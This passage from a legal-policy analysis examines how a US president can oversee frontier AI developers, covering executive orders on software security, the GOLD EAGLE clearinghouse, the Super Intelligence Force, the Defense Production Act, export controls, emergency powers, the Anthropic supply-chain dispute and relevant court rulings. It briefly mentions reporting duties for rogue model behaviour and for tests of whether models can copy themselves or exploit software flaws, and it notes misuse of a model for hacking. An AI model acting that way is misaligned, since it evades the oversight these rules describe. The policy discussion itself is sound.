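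Executive Order 14144, which Biden signed on 16 January 2025, tried to add those checks. It worked in several steps:

1. The budget office would recommend contract language to the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook.
2. The council would amend the regulation, and suppliers would then have to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers.
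3. CISA would check a sample of the attestations against the evidence.
4. The national cyber director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer failures to the attorney general.

These steps could also have helped customers outside government. Software companies rarely use a less secure development process for them than for federal buyers. If a failure had been published, any bank or hospital considering the product would have been able to see it.

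Trump removed the checks with Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, before the new contract terms had taken effect. The White House called the checks burdensome and said they put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. The complaint has some merit, since a company can document its procedures perfectly and still ship a dangerous bug. But an attestation proves little if nobody verifies it, which is why the checks were added. Neither administration had evidence of how well they worked in practice, because Trump cancelled them before they could produce any.

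Executive Order 14306 cut back purchasing rules but kept a plan to require a federal security label on internet-connected consumer devices that agencies buy, starting in January 2027. It also told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include flaws in AI software in their existing vulnerability work by November 2025. The older attestation requirement lasted until January 2026, when the budget office withdrew it and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers.

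A purchasing condition can bind only companies that sell to the government, directly or through another supplier. It would not affect a developer with no federal customers, however capable its model.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The White House announced the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse on 14 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), twelve days after the deadline for forming it. The Treasury may have met the deadline without publicity, since The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described the clearinghouse as already operating by the time of the announcement.

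Two banks might use AI models to scan the same open-source library, a piece of free software that many products share, and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the library would receive two reports and have to work out that both describe the same flaw. The clearinghouse could match the reports, confirm the flaw and send the volunteers one report, marked as urgent or not. The volunteers would still have to write the patch, and both banks would have to install it.

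The White House said in July that GOLD EAGLE had begun collecting and prioritising vulnerabilities from across industries, a claim CyberScoop also reported. The announcement did not give the number of flaws received, confirmed or patched, or name the companies and open-source groups taking part. Even a large number of reports would be weak evidence of better security. A better measure would be the time from the first report of a serious flaw to a patch on most of the affected machines, compared with similar flaws that never went through the clearinghouse.

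Accounts also differ on who is in charge of the clearinghouse, which matters to a company that wants to know who will see its report. The Record placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, while GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that CISA released it in collaboration with the Treasury.

GovCIO Media mainly argued that GOLD EAGLE will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. One reason for companies to hesitate is that attackers would want to steal reports of unpatched flaws. Another is that the NSA, which had a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, also collects foreign intelligence and can use unpatched flaws to do so. Since before 2017, the government has had a process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use, but the order does not mention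 that process and leaves open whether it applies to reports from companies.

Lawsuits are another worry for companies, and a president can do little about them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. That protection lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. An executive order could not have restored the protection in the meantime, because only Congress can give companies that kind of immunity.

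Companies can also report their findings elsewhere. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), which Wiley published in September, described GOLD EAGLE as one of several new federal, state and private schemes. A clearinghouse that is supposed to prevent duplicate scans needs information about most of the scans, and it will receive less if companies divide their reports among several schemes. Competition might still produce a better service.

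### The Super Intelligence Force

The other new body of 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, has even less law behind it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that it would answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Besides Clayton, who leads it, the members are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
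- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force had formally adopted a charter by 15 October. The September executive order on the term "super intelligence" did not create the force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* described that order as coming earlier.

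A president does not need a statute to ask four officials to meet and coordinate policy, but neither a social media post nor a charter can give those officials authority over a company. Each member keeps the powers of his office. For instance, Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, and Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving consumers. They had those powers on 3 October, and Congress's limits on those powers still apply.

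The task force's first assignment is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That makes it due in the first half of February 2027, depending on when the count began. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, called the mandate "daunting" because the force has to reconcile Cabinet factions that are fiercely divided over AI. The four officials can draft a common position, but only Trump can make the rest of the Cabinet accept it.

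The force has already told AI labs to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their systems and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The charter cannot make this demand legally binding or attach a fine to it. A lab might comply anyway, since the people asking include a major buyer of its products and the head of an agency that could investigate it.

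The Justice Department launched a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Bonk (2026) reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* that the task force is supposed to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

### What audits of earlier orders found

It is too early for a full audit of the June 2026 order. Reviews of earlier orders give some idea of what to expect, though their results look contradictory at first.

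Lawrence, Cui and Ho published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* at Stanford University in December 2022. They searched for public evidence that agencies had met the requirements in two AI orders from Trump's first term and in the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had not published a required plan identifying their powers to regulate AI, and roughly half had not filed an inventory of their own uses of AI.

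Agencies seemed to do much better at carrying out Biden's Executive Order 14110. In October 2024 the White House announced that they had finished every task due in the order's first year, more than 100. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed only 13 of the order's requirements, all on AI management and staffing. It reported in September 2024 that the responsible agencies had fully met all 13.

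| Review | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, December 2022 | Requirements in two AI orders and one statute | Public evidence for fewer than 40% |
| GAO, December 2023 | AI inventories at 23 large agencies | 20 reported about 1,200 uses in total; 15 of those inventories had gaps or errors |
| GAO, April 2024 | 55 leadership and oversight requirements in Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity | 49 complete, 5 partly complete, 1 not applicable |
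| GAO, September 2024 | 13 management and staffing requirements in Executive Order 14110 | All 13 complete |
| White House, October 2024 | Tasks due in the first year of Executive Order 14110 | All complete, more than 100 |

Methods explain some of the difference between the Stanford, GAO and White House findings. The Stanford researchers relied on public documents, so an agency that wrote its plan but kept it private would have counted as a failure. GAO can request internal records and interview officials. The White House was assessing its own work. The tasks also differed, and setting up a council or naming a chief AI officer is much easier than finding every AI system in a large department.

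GAO's December 2023 review shows that a task can be marked complete even when the work is flawed. Twenty of the 23 agencies had filed an inventory, and a tracker that recorded only filings would have counted all 20 as complete. But GAO found that only five inventories gave complete information on every use, and two agencies had listed systems that were not AI. An official relying on those inventories to find risky software would have missed some systems and wasted time on others.

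Agencies sometimes miss deadlines set by statute too. The AI in Government Act required the budget office to issue guidance on AI within 270 days, by September 2021, but the office issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late. Congress can at least fund the work, require reports and write the requirement so that it remains in force after a change of president.

CISA released a directive and the Treasury formed a clearinghouse, so both tasks in the June 2026 order count as done, whether or not the number of unpatched machines falls. This will make it easy to judge the order generously.

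Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that officials carry out a president's command promptly when the president is clearly behind it, the wording is plain, the command is public, they control everything they need to carry it out, and they accept the president's right to give it. Andrew Rudalevige, in *By Executive Order* (2021), studied more than 500 orders and over 200 that presidents never issued. He found that agencies often shape orders before the president signs them, and sometimes propose them. An agency is naturally quicker to carry out an order it helped write.

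Both accounts fit what happened in the summer of 2026. CISA controlled everything it needed to rewrite its patching rules, which it had been developing since 2019, and it finished in eight days. The Treasury could announce a clearinghouse almost as easily. But for the clearinghouse to work, the department needs AI companies to report flaws, software makers to supply patches, and banks and utilities to install them promptly, and Trump cannot order any of them to help.

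## Statutes a president can use to bind private developers

An executive order can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or Congress grants, so in practice a president who wants to compel an AI developer needs a statute. Congress has not passed one for frontier models, so the president must rely on laws written for arms production, exports, foreign emergencies and government purchasing.

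Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the options in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They considered the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act particularly promising for tracking or licensing frontier models, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. In 2026 the government also labelled an AI company a supply chain risk, a step that falls under procurement law.

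| Statute | What must be true before the president can use it | Maximum criminal penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges that national defence calls for it; controlling civilian distribution takes further findings | $10,000 and one year in prison | Expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | An item leaves the country or reaches a foreign national | $1 million and 20 years | No expiry date |
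| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | $1 million and 20 years | No expiry date, but each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it |
| Supplier-exclusion laws (2011 and 2018) | An official finds a supply chain risk | None for the excluded company, which loses sales | The military law is permanent; the 2018 act runs to the end of 2033 |

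Breaches of the export and emergency-powers laws can also bring civil penalties of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government can impose these penalties without proving intent.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War so that factories would supply the armed forces first. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of the act's original seven sets of powers lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and set prices. Of the three that remain, Title I contains the priority and allocation powers that Trump invoked for meat processing in 2020. Title III lets the president pay companies to expand production, and Title VII lets the president demand information.

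Presidents now use the Defense Production Act for much more than weapons. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that Trump turned to it in October 2026 to raise fuel output. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that administrations of both parties had made it a general-purpose economic tool. Congress is partly responsible because it has broadened the act's definition of national defence, according to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*.

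President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from hackers. They also had to report who held the models' weights (the numbers produced in training that are needed to run a copy) and how they protected those weights.

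Companies also had to report the results of their safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, they had to include results from any tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself to other machines. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. These requirements did not let the government stop a model's release, but a company could not lawfully refuse to report.

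The case for using the act this way is fairly good. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president require reports needed to administer the act, and it mentions studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department often conducts such surveys. In November 2026, Commerce and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to 3D printing in defence production, Newsroom America reported. Biden's lawyers wrote section 4.2 to fit this practice, giving its purpose as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The armed forces would have reason to ask whether a model they depend on had been stolen.

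But Biden's order differed from a survey of manufacturers, which is a single set of questions about what an industry can make. The order created a continuing duty to report on products that did not exist yet, and much of the information concerned their safety rather than the country's capacity to produce them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that the order relied on a Cold War defence law for testing and reporting rules. Under Section 705, officials are also expected to define the purpose of an inquiry first and check that no other agency already has adequate data. These steps suit a specific investigation better than permanent supervision.

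No court settled the argument. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a regulation to make them quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could do. One example was a model that enabled powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which fairly describes what Mythos Preview could do two and a half years later. Because a company planning a training run cannot measure an ability the model does not have yet, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual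 calculations such as a multiplication or an addition.

Engineers usually estimate the total number of operations in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The estimate uses six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

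Take a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

The result is 20% over the threshold, so the developer must report. If the developer used 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and no report would be required. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. A model with 1 trillion parameters that used 100 billion for each token would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the same 20 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the threshold.

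The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. For computing clusters in a single data centre, the threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Clusters run well below their theoretical maximum during training. At 40% of it, the same training would take 29 days, so the threshold covered data centres that could train a reportable model in about a month.

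The June 2026 order's hacking benchmark is a better measure of the danger than computing power, because it could cover a small model with strong hacking abilities and would exclude a huge model with weak ones. A developer can, for example, train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's skill with far less computing power.

With the compute threshold, a developer can work out before training starts whether it has to report, and an official can check the arithmetic against the size of the data centre. The June order's threshold is classified, so a developer cannot be sure in advance whether a model will meet it, and test results also depend on the testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the tools around a model and the skill of its operator matter a great deal, and that AI companies admit their own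 evaluations are sensitive to such factors. A model could fall below the NSA's threshold in August and exceed it in October because somebody had built better tools for it.

A government could use computing power to decide who must report and a hacking test to decide which models need more attention. Biden's order was moving roughly in that direction, while the June order has only a voluntary hacking test.

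### Priority orders and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Title I of the Defense Production Act is much more forceful than the power to request reports. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act, probably Title I, against Anthropic. The company sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A January Pentagon memorandum had set a 180-day deadline for all of the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, 27 February, to agree to that condition.

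Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several demands the government might make under Title I. The easiest to defend is a demand for priority, under which the Pentagon would buy the same product as other customers but get it sooner. The Pentagon routinely does this with other suppliers, including software companies.

A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is harder to judge. The government could argue that the model is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ, and cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. The act does not clearly allow the government to demand one. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for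 an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government a slightly stronger case, although presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safety limits, because the retrained model would look much more like a new product. Such an order would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's training choices as speech.

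If the government wanted early access to a model for cyber defence, Title I would give it a decent argument for priority over other customers when the model was already on sale. The government would have more trouble demanding an unreleased model, because the developer could say that it did not yet supply that product to anyone. The June 2026 order is mostly about unreleased models, so Title I is an unreliable substitute for the order's voluntary framework.

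Delaying a model's release is even further from the purpose of the Defense Production Act. A priority order requires a company to supply a particular customer, but a delay would require forbidding it to supply anyone else. The president would have to rely on the act's allocation power and, to control the civilian market, show that the model was scarce, critical and essential to defence. Scarcity would be difficult to show because the developer can serve more customers by renting more computers.

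The government can put pressure on a company even with a weak legal case. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected that if Hegseth carried out the threat, Anthropic would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency halt. He also thought the uncertainty might help the Pentagon, which only needed the threat to be credible enough to change Anthropic's mind.

### An expiry date six days away

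Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry of the temporary provisions from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September shows that a clause in a stopgap spending bill moved it again, to 11 December. Trump signed the bill the next day, GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. On 5 December 2026 the temporary provisions therefore had six days left.

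Congress has usually renewed the act, though sometimes late. It let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but work on existing ones continues. The power to demand information would also lapse, because it is not in one of the few sections that Congress made permanent. If a president revived Biden's reporting duty under this act, the duty would depend on Congress continuing to renew it.

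One permanent section, which covers voluntary agreements, could be useful for cyber defence. It lets companies cooperate on a defence problem with government approval and some protection from antitrust law, but it does not force any company to join. AI developers could need that protection to coordinate the timing of releases or share reports of software flaws.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also raise the act's $10,000 fine to $100,000, according to the text on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor.

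### The Export Control Reform Act and single-company letters

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to keep goods, software and technology with military uses away from foreign rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces it through the Export Administration Regulations. Sharing technology within the United States can also count as an export under these regulations. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, this counts as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

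Most licence requirements are in published rules that apply to every exporter. But the regulations also let the bureau notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, destination or customer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. In August 2022 the bureau used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. It published a general rule that October.

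A letter can take effect on the day it arrives, which makes the act the fastest statute on the list for responding to a newly released model. The bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, because the act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure. It also exempts them from the usual form of court review, although a company can still challenge them on constitutional grounds.

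The Commerce Department justified its June 2026 directive to Anthropic by citing "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, RUSI reported. That phrase comes from a section of the 2018 act that requires officials to identify such technologies and control their export. Under the section, officials may inform a person that a licence is required as an interim control, which supports the department's position. But the process of identifying a technology should also include public comment, which a private letter to one company does not provide.

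### Is using a hosted model an export?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models on their own or rented servers. A user in Paris can send a question and receive an answer without the weights leaving those servers. Sending the weights to Paris would plainly be an export, but it is much less obvious that sending an answer exports the model.

The Commerce Department's own guidance is a problem for the government here. Since 2009 the department has advised that renting computing power to a foreign customer over the internet is a service, not an export of the computer. By the same logic, a user who rents time on a model has not received the model. In 2024 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the act, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted that the existing text covered it.

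One point in the government's favour is that a model's answer can itself contain controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign user the design of a missile component, the effect is the same as if an American engineer had emailed the drawings. The regulations have also covered some hacking tools since 2022, so a working exploit might qualify. This is a good reason to require a licence for certain answers, or for users who are likely to seek them, but it does little to justify cutting off a foreign student who wants help with an essay.

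The act also does not cover an American who uses the model inside the United States, but a letter can affect that person indirectly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic turned the two models off for all customers because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept serving Americans, so an export control's effect on domestic users may depend on how well a company can verify who its customers are.

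### Open-weight models

The regulations exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. So once a developer has put a model's weights on a public website, copying them to another country generally needs no licence.

The Commerce Department followed this principle in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, when it issued the first export rule written specifically for model weights. The rule required licences to export unpublished weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's 2023 order. It exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less capable than the best open ones, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free to download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

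The exclusion for published material is in the regulations, not the act, so the department could narrow it without Congress. It has already done so by keeping controls on certain published encryption software and on some computer files for making guns that are posted online. The department could make a similar exception for model weights, but this would restrict publication itself and would certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

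Timing matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. Before publication, the weights are private technology, and the department could try to require a licence by letter. After publication, the developer no longer has control, as Khawam notes, and copies can spread to any country. A licence requirement imposed a day after publication therefore has almost no effect, whereas Anthropic could switch off a hosted model three days after launch.

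An American export rule also does little about a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. RUSI observes that some open models are closing in on the best closed models on hacking tests, although closed models still lead in the hardest kinds of exploitation. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a natural candidate because few companies make them and customs officers can find them in shipments.

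### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents mostly use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose sanctions. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, regulate or block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

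Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents have kept it in force. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump used it as the basis for an order to make American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order extended Trump's to cover AI.

Under Biden's plan, a cloud company would have had to tell the Commerce Department whenever a foreign customer rented its computers to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. A model again counted as one if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a very large computing cluster. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The department proposed a regulation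 in January 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The revocation did not affect Trump's 2021 order, which was a separate document.

This was a cautious use of the act, since it dealt with foreign customers of American companies. A president could go further and restrict foreign access to a dangerous model, and there is some evidence of a foreign threat. According to RUSI, Anthropic said that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial AI model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. It would be harder to use the act against an American company that released its model to American customers, because the transactions would be domestic even if the threat were foreign. The Supreme Court's recent decision against Trump's emergency tariffs will also make lawyers more cautious about new interpretations of the act.

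The act is better suited to keeping foreign AI out of the United States. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The department could try to ban a chatbot run from China in the same way. That would protect American users from a hostile supplier but would not affect Mythos or any other American model.

Congress also limited the act to protect the exchange of ideas. The president cannot use it to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The act's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, so it did not have AI models in mind.

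Published weights have a reasonable claim to the exemption, because they are a file of numbers that anyone can download and the exemption applies regardless of format. The government could reply that a model is a working tool rather than a source of information, and that the exemption leaves out some exports that other laws control for security reasons. A hosted model has a weaker claim, because the Treasury's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. So although nobody can switch off an open-weight model, a president might find it harder to use this act against one than against a hosted service.

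### Excluding a supplier as a security risk

Two laws let officials go beyond ordinary purchasing conditions and shut out a supplier because it poses a supply chain risk.

The military law began as a temporary power in 2011 and is now section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code. It applies to purchases for national security systems and defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, for example by hiding unwanted functions in it. The defense secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

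The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the rest of the government. A council of agencies can recommend excluding a supplier or removing its products, and the secretary of homeland security, the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence can then issue the order. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, and can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. The first published order under the act, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company.

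Both laws came out of worries about hostile foreign suppliers. In 2026, after the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The best argument for the designation is that the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that might restrict their use of a model during an operation. That concern is real, but the dispute was over contract terms that Anthropic stated openly, and the statutory definition is about sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon could have addressed this concern by buying from another supplier.

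Rozenshtein also found it difficult to reconcile the label with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government would be treating Claude as too risky to buy under the exclusion laws while claiming under the act that it was so essential to national defence that Anthropic must supply it.

An excluded developer can still release its model to the public, and a private hospital or bank can still buy it. But the developer can also lose business from federal contractors, who may have to remove the product from the systems they run for the government and may decide it is simpler to stop using it altogether. RUSI argued that a company that had just received such a designation would have little leverage to refuse the government's next request for "voluntary" early access to its models.

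## Court rulings that limit orders and informal pressure

Anthropic challenged its exclusion from Pentagon contracts in two federal courts. By the end of September 2026, one had ruled for the company and the other for the government. These are among the first rulings on how far a president can go in pressuring a frontier AI developer, but they mostly concern government purchasing. Lawyers assessing whether a president could ban a model's release or force a developer to hand it over still have to reason from older cases about steel mills, tariffs and pesticides.

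### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman signed an executive order directing his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills, and the companies sued Sawyer. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the order was unlawful because neither the Constitution nor a statute gave Truman the power to seize the mills. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government at the time to take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted it had not met them.

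Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has said nothing. The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress and the president may share authority.
3. Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

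Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize private property, and Truman's order was inconsistent with them. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court noted that in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in emergencies.

An executive order that invites AI developers to bring new models to government testers compels nobody outside the government, so the president needs little more than the power to direct the testers. Section 3 of the June 2026 order is of this kind, and a challenge based on *Youngstown* would almost certainly fail.

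A second order might require developers to submit safety reports under the Defense Production Act. It would fall into the first category if the act covers such reports, so the parties would argue in court over what the act means. If the judges read the act narrowly, the president would need another source of power, and the Constitution provides no obvious one for demanding a private company's test results.

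Suppose an order bans the release of any model above a hacking threshold and cites only national security. Truman lost in *Youngstown* even though he faced a war and a threatened shortage of steel for weapons. Developers would argue that the ban belongs in the third category because it would bypass conditions Congress attached to the Defense Production Act and the export laws. The president could answer that Congress has never addressed the release of AI models, which would put the ban in the second category. But he would still need a constitutional power to stop a domestic sale, and the court in *Youngstown* refused to extend the commander-in-chief power that far. A short emergency order during an actual cyberattack would be harder to judge, and no court has considered one for a frontier model.

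### Old statutes and new uses

Most orders that bind companies rely on a statute, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it riskier to use an old statute for a new purpose.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned limits on power stations that assumed a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the limits on a little-known part of the Clean Air Act. The court ruled 6–3 that an agency claiming so large a power must show clear authorisation from Congress, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine.

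In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, again by 6–3. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits.

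In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the act, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The act lists nine things a president can do, including "block" and "prohibit", but taxing is not among them. No earlier president had used it for tariffs in its nearly 50 years.

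The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons. Only John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, and Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". That seems right, but a weaker doctrine should not reassure a president much, since three justices ruled against Trump without relying on it.

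An order to block a foreign military's access to an American model would be easier to defend in court than the tariffs, because blocking is one of the powers the act lists. An order that used the Defense Production Act to license every frontier model would be much harder to defend, because it would base a power of great economic importance on broad wording from 1950 that no president has used in this way.

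The justices also disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and that the tariffs' effect on foreign affairs made no difference. Kavanaugh had argued in a 2025 opinion that the doctrine does not apply in national security or foreign policy cases, because Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion there. Neither view had five votes in the tariff case.

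Older rulings on deference are also mixed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a dispute over a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that judges are traditionally reluctant to intrude on military and national security decisions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted the government's judgment about the danger of helping terrorist groups but warned that judges cannot abdicate their role. A court would therefore probably defer more to the NSA's view of how dangerous a model is than to the White House's view of what a statute allows.

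The stricter approach may not apply to export controls. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from that act's review provisions. It is therefore unclear how closely a court would check a claim that using a hosted model counts as an export.

### Speech, code and model weights

Even a clear statute cannot authorise an executive order that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts began to apply this protection to software in disputes over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online without an export licence, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a court order against posting a program that unlocked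 DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, so the government needed a less compelling justification than it would for suppressing an idea.

Neither case clearly covers model weights. In both, people wrote the code and other programmers could read it, whereas training produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them the way they read a program. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, and others study them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) called their First Amendment status unclear, and no court has settled the question for a frontier model.

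The answer matters most for open-weight models. If publishing weights is protected speech, an order against publication would be a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech in advance. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified stopping newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

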